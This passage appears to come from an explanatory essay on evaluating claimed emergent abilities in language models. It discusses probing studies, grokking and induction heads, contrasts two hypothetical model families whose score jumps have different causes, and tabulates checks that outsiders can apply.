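In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied these two steps in models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. To separate an option's position from its letter, they reassigned the letters at random and left the options in place. Just after the last option, the probes could identify the position of the model's chosen option but not its new letter. Near the point where the model answers, the probes could identify the letter but no longer the position. The models apparently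 choose an option first and attach the letter afterwards.

A model could therefore get the first step right and the second one wrong. Wong and colleagues did not test whether this happens in models that still score at chance, since both of their models could already answer by letter. An evaluator who tests for this with a probe needs a control, because the probe can learn to answer some questions by itself. One option is to train the same probe on activations from a model with random parameters and see how well it does.

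Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, were mostly responsible for producing the answer letter in the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 7B. At most four of the 32 heads in any layer noticeably raised the probability of an answer letter. Learning to answer by letter therefore changes the model in an identifiable way, even though it adds no knowledge of any subject.

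In the constructed case, the probe finds the right option on 41% of questions in the small X model, which answers only 28% correctly by letter. In the small Y model, the probe does no better than guessing on the calculations.

#### Sudden behavior and gradual mechanisms

A sudden change in behavior can come from a gradual change inside the model. The clearest example in the survey by Barez and colleagues is grokking, which researchers have studied mostly in small networks that learn arithmetic. The network soon memorizes its training examples but stays near chance on new ones for a long time, and then its accuracy on them rises quickly. Researchers who examined the insides of such networks found that a general method, one that also works on new examples, had been developing while accuracy was still near chance. Accuracy jumped when that method became dominant and the memorizing parts disappeared.

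The survey describes a different pattern for induction heads, which are attention heads that let a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the same text. In one set of models, these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the models' use of earlier text improved sharply in the same period. To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the architecture so that one-layer models could form them. Those models then gained the ability, which one-layer models otherwise never develop. Even so, the individual heads may change gradually. In other experiments, many heads each developed this behavior slowly, and their combined effect was a sharp change.

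These findings make the internal definition of emergence hard to apply. In grokking, accuracy jumps but the underlying mechanism grows gradually, so grokking counts as emergence only if the definition requires a different mechanism rather than an abrupt internal change. Barez and colleagues avoid the problem by using "phase transition" for any qualitative change in behavior or mechanism, whether or not it is abrupt. They add that nobody yet knows how to tell which changes in behavior reflect real changes inside the model.

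Internal measurements might also give advance warning, because in some experiments the mechanism formed before the behavior changed. But nearly all of this evidence is retrospective, as the survey points out. Researchers found the mechanism in a finished model, then looked for it in earlier checkpoints. An evaluator waiting for an unknown ability would not know what to look for.

Claims of hidden transitions also vary in quality. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a transition that does not appear in the loss curve of a 3.6-million-parameter model, which learned to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. Hong and Hong measured properties of the words the model produced, such as their length and how many were correctly formed. These measurements provide evidence about the model's behavior, but little evidence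 about the mechanism behind the transition or about larger models.

### Two verdicts on the same score

X really did change how it handles the test, but the scientific knowledge of the X family grew at the expected rate. The jump disappears with full-text answers and after practice, and probes of the small models suggest that they had knowledge their letter answers did not show. The extra exam questions in X's training data explain the change.

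As far as these checks can establish, Y has a new capability. It can do two-step calculations that the smaller models could not do, whether they answered with letters or in full text, wrote out their working, or practiced first. This conclusion is provisional because someone may still find a prompt that lets a smaller model do them.

The label "emergent" remains a separate matter, and the answer differs by definition:

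| What "emergent" requires | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A sharp rise in the original score | Yes | Yes |
| A rise that smaller models could not have predicted | No, once they have had practice | Yes, so far |
| A different internal mechanism | Yes, for attaching letters | Unknown until someone finds it |
| No basis in the training data | No | No, if the data include worked calculations |

A safety evaluator should respond differently to the first two verdicts than to the third. For X, the evaluator should retest the smaller models in plain language, because they may already have the knowledge that caused concern. For Y, the evaluator should test the new ability separately, including on tasks outside the benchmark that also depend on calculation.

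### What an outsider can check

Most people who want to judge a reported jump can't retrain the model, and many can't see its probabilities. The table covers outsiders who receive only the model's text and outsiders who can download its weights. A developer can in principle do everything listed.

| Check | Text only | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecast and sampling error | Only with results for smaller models | Yes, if the family includes smaller models |
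| 2. Training seeds | No | Only if the developer released several runs |
| 3. Log-odds and Brier score | Roughly, from repeated answers | Yes |
| 4. Which questions moved | Yes, while the smaller models remain available | Yes, if the family includes smaller models |
| 5. Letters against full text | Color task, and letters against written answers | Yes |
| 6. Contamination and practice | No direct search of the data | Only if the training data are public too |
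| 7. Fresh and open-ended questions | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Help for smaller models | Better prompts, and finetuning if the provider allows it | Yes |
| 9. Internal measurements | No | Yes |

An outsider with only text access could work out most of what happened in family X. If the smaller models were still available, the color task and written answers would show that they had trouble with letters, not science. Family Y is harder to assess. Fresh questions would confirm that the model can do the calculations, but only someone with results from the smaller models could show that the ability was unexpected. If the company keeps its training data secret, an outsider also cannot apply the definition in *Position*, which requires showing that the data contained no basis for the ability.
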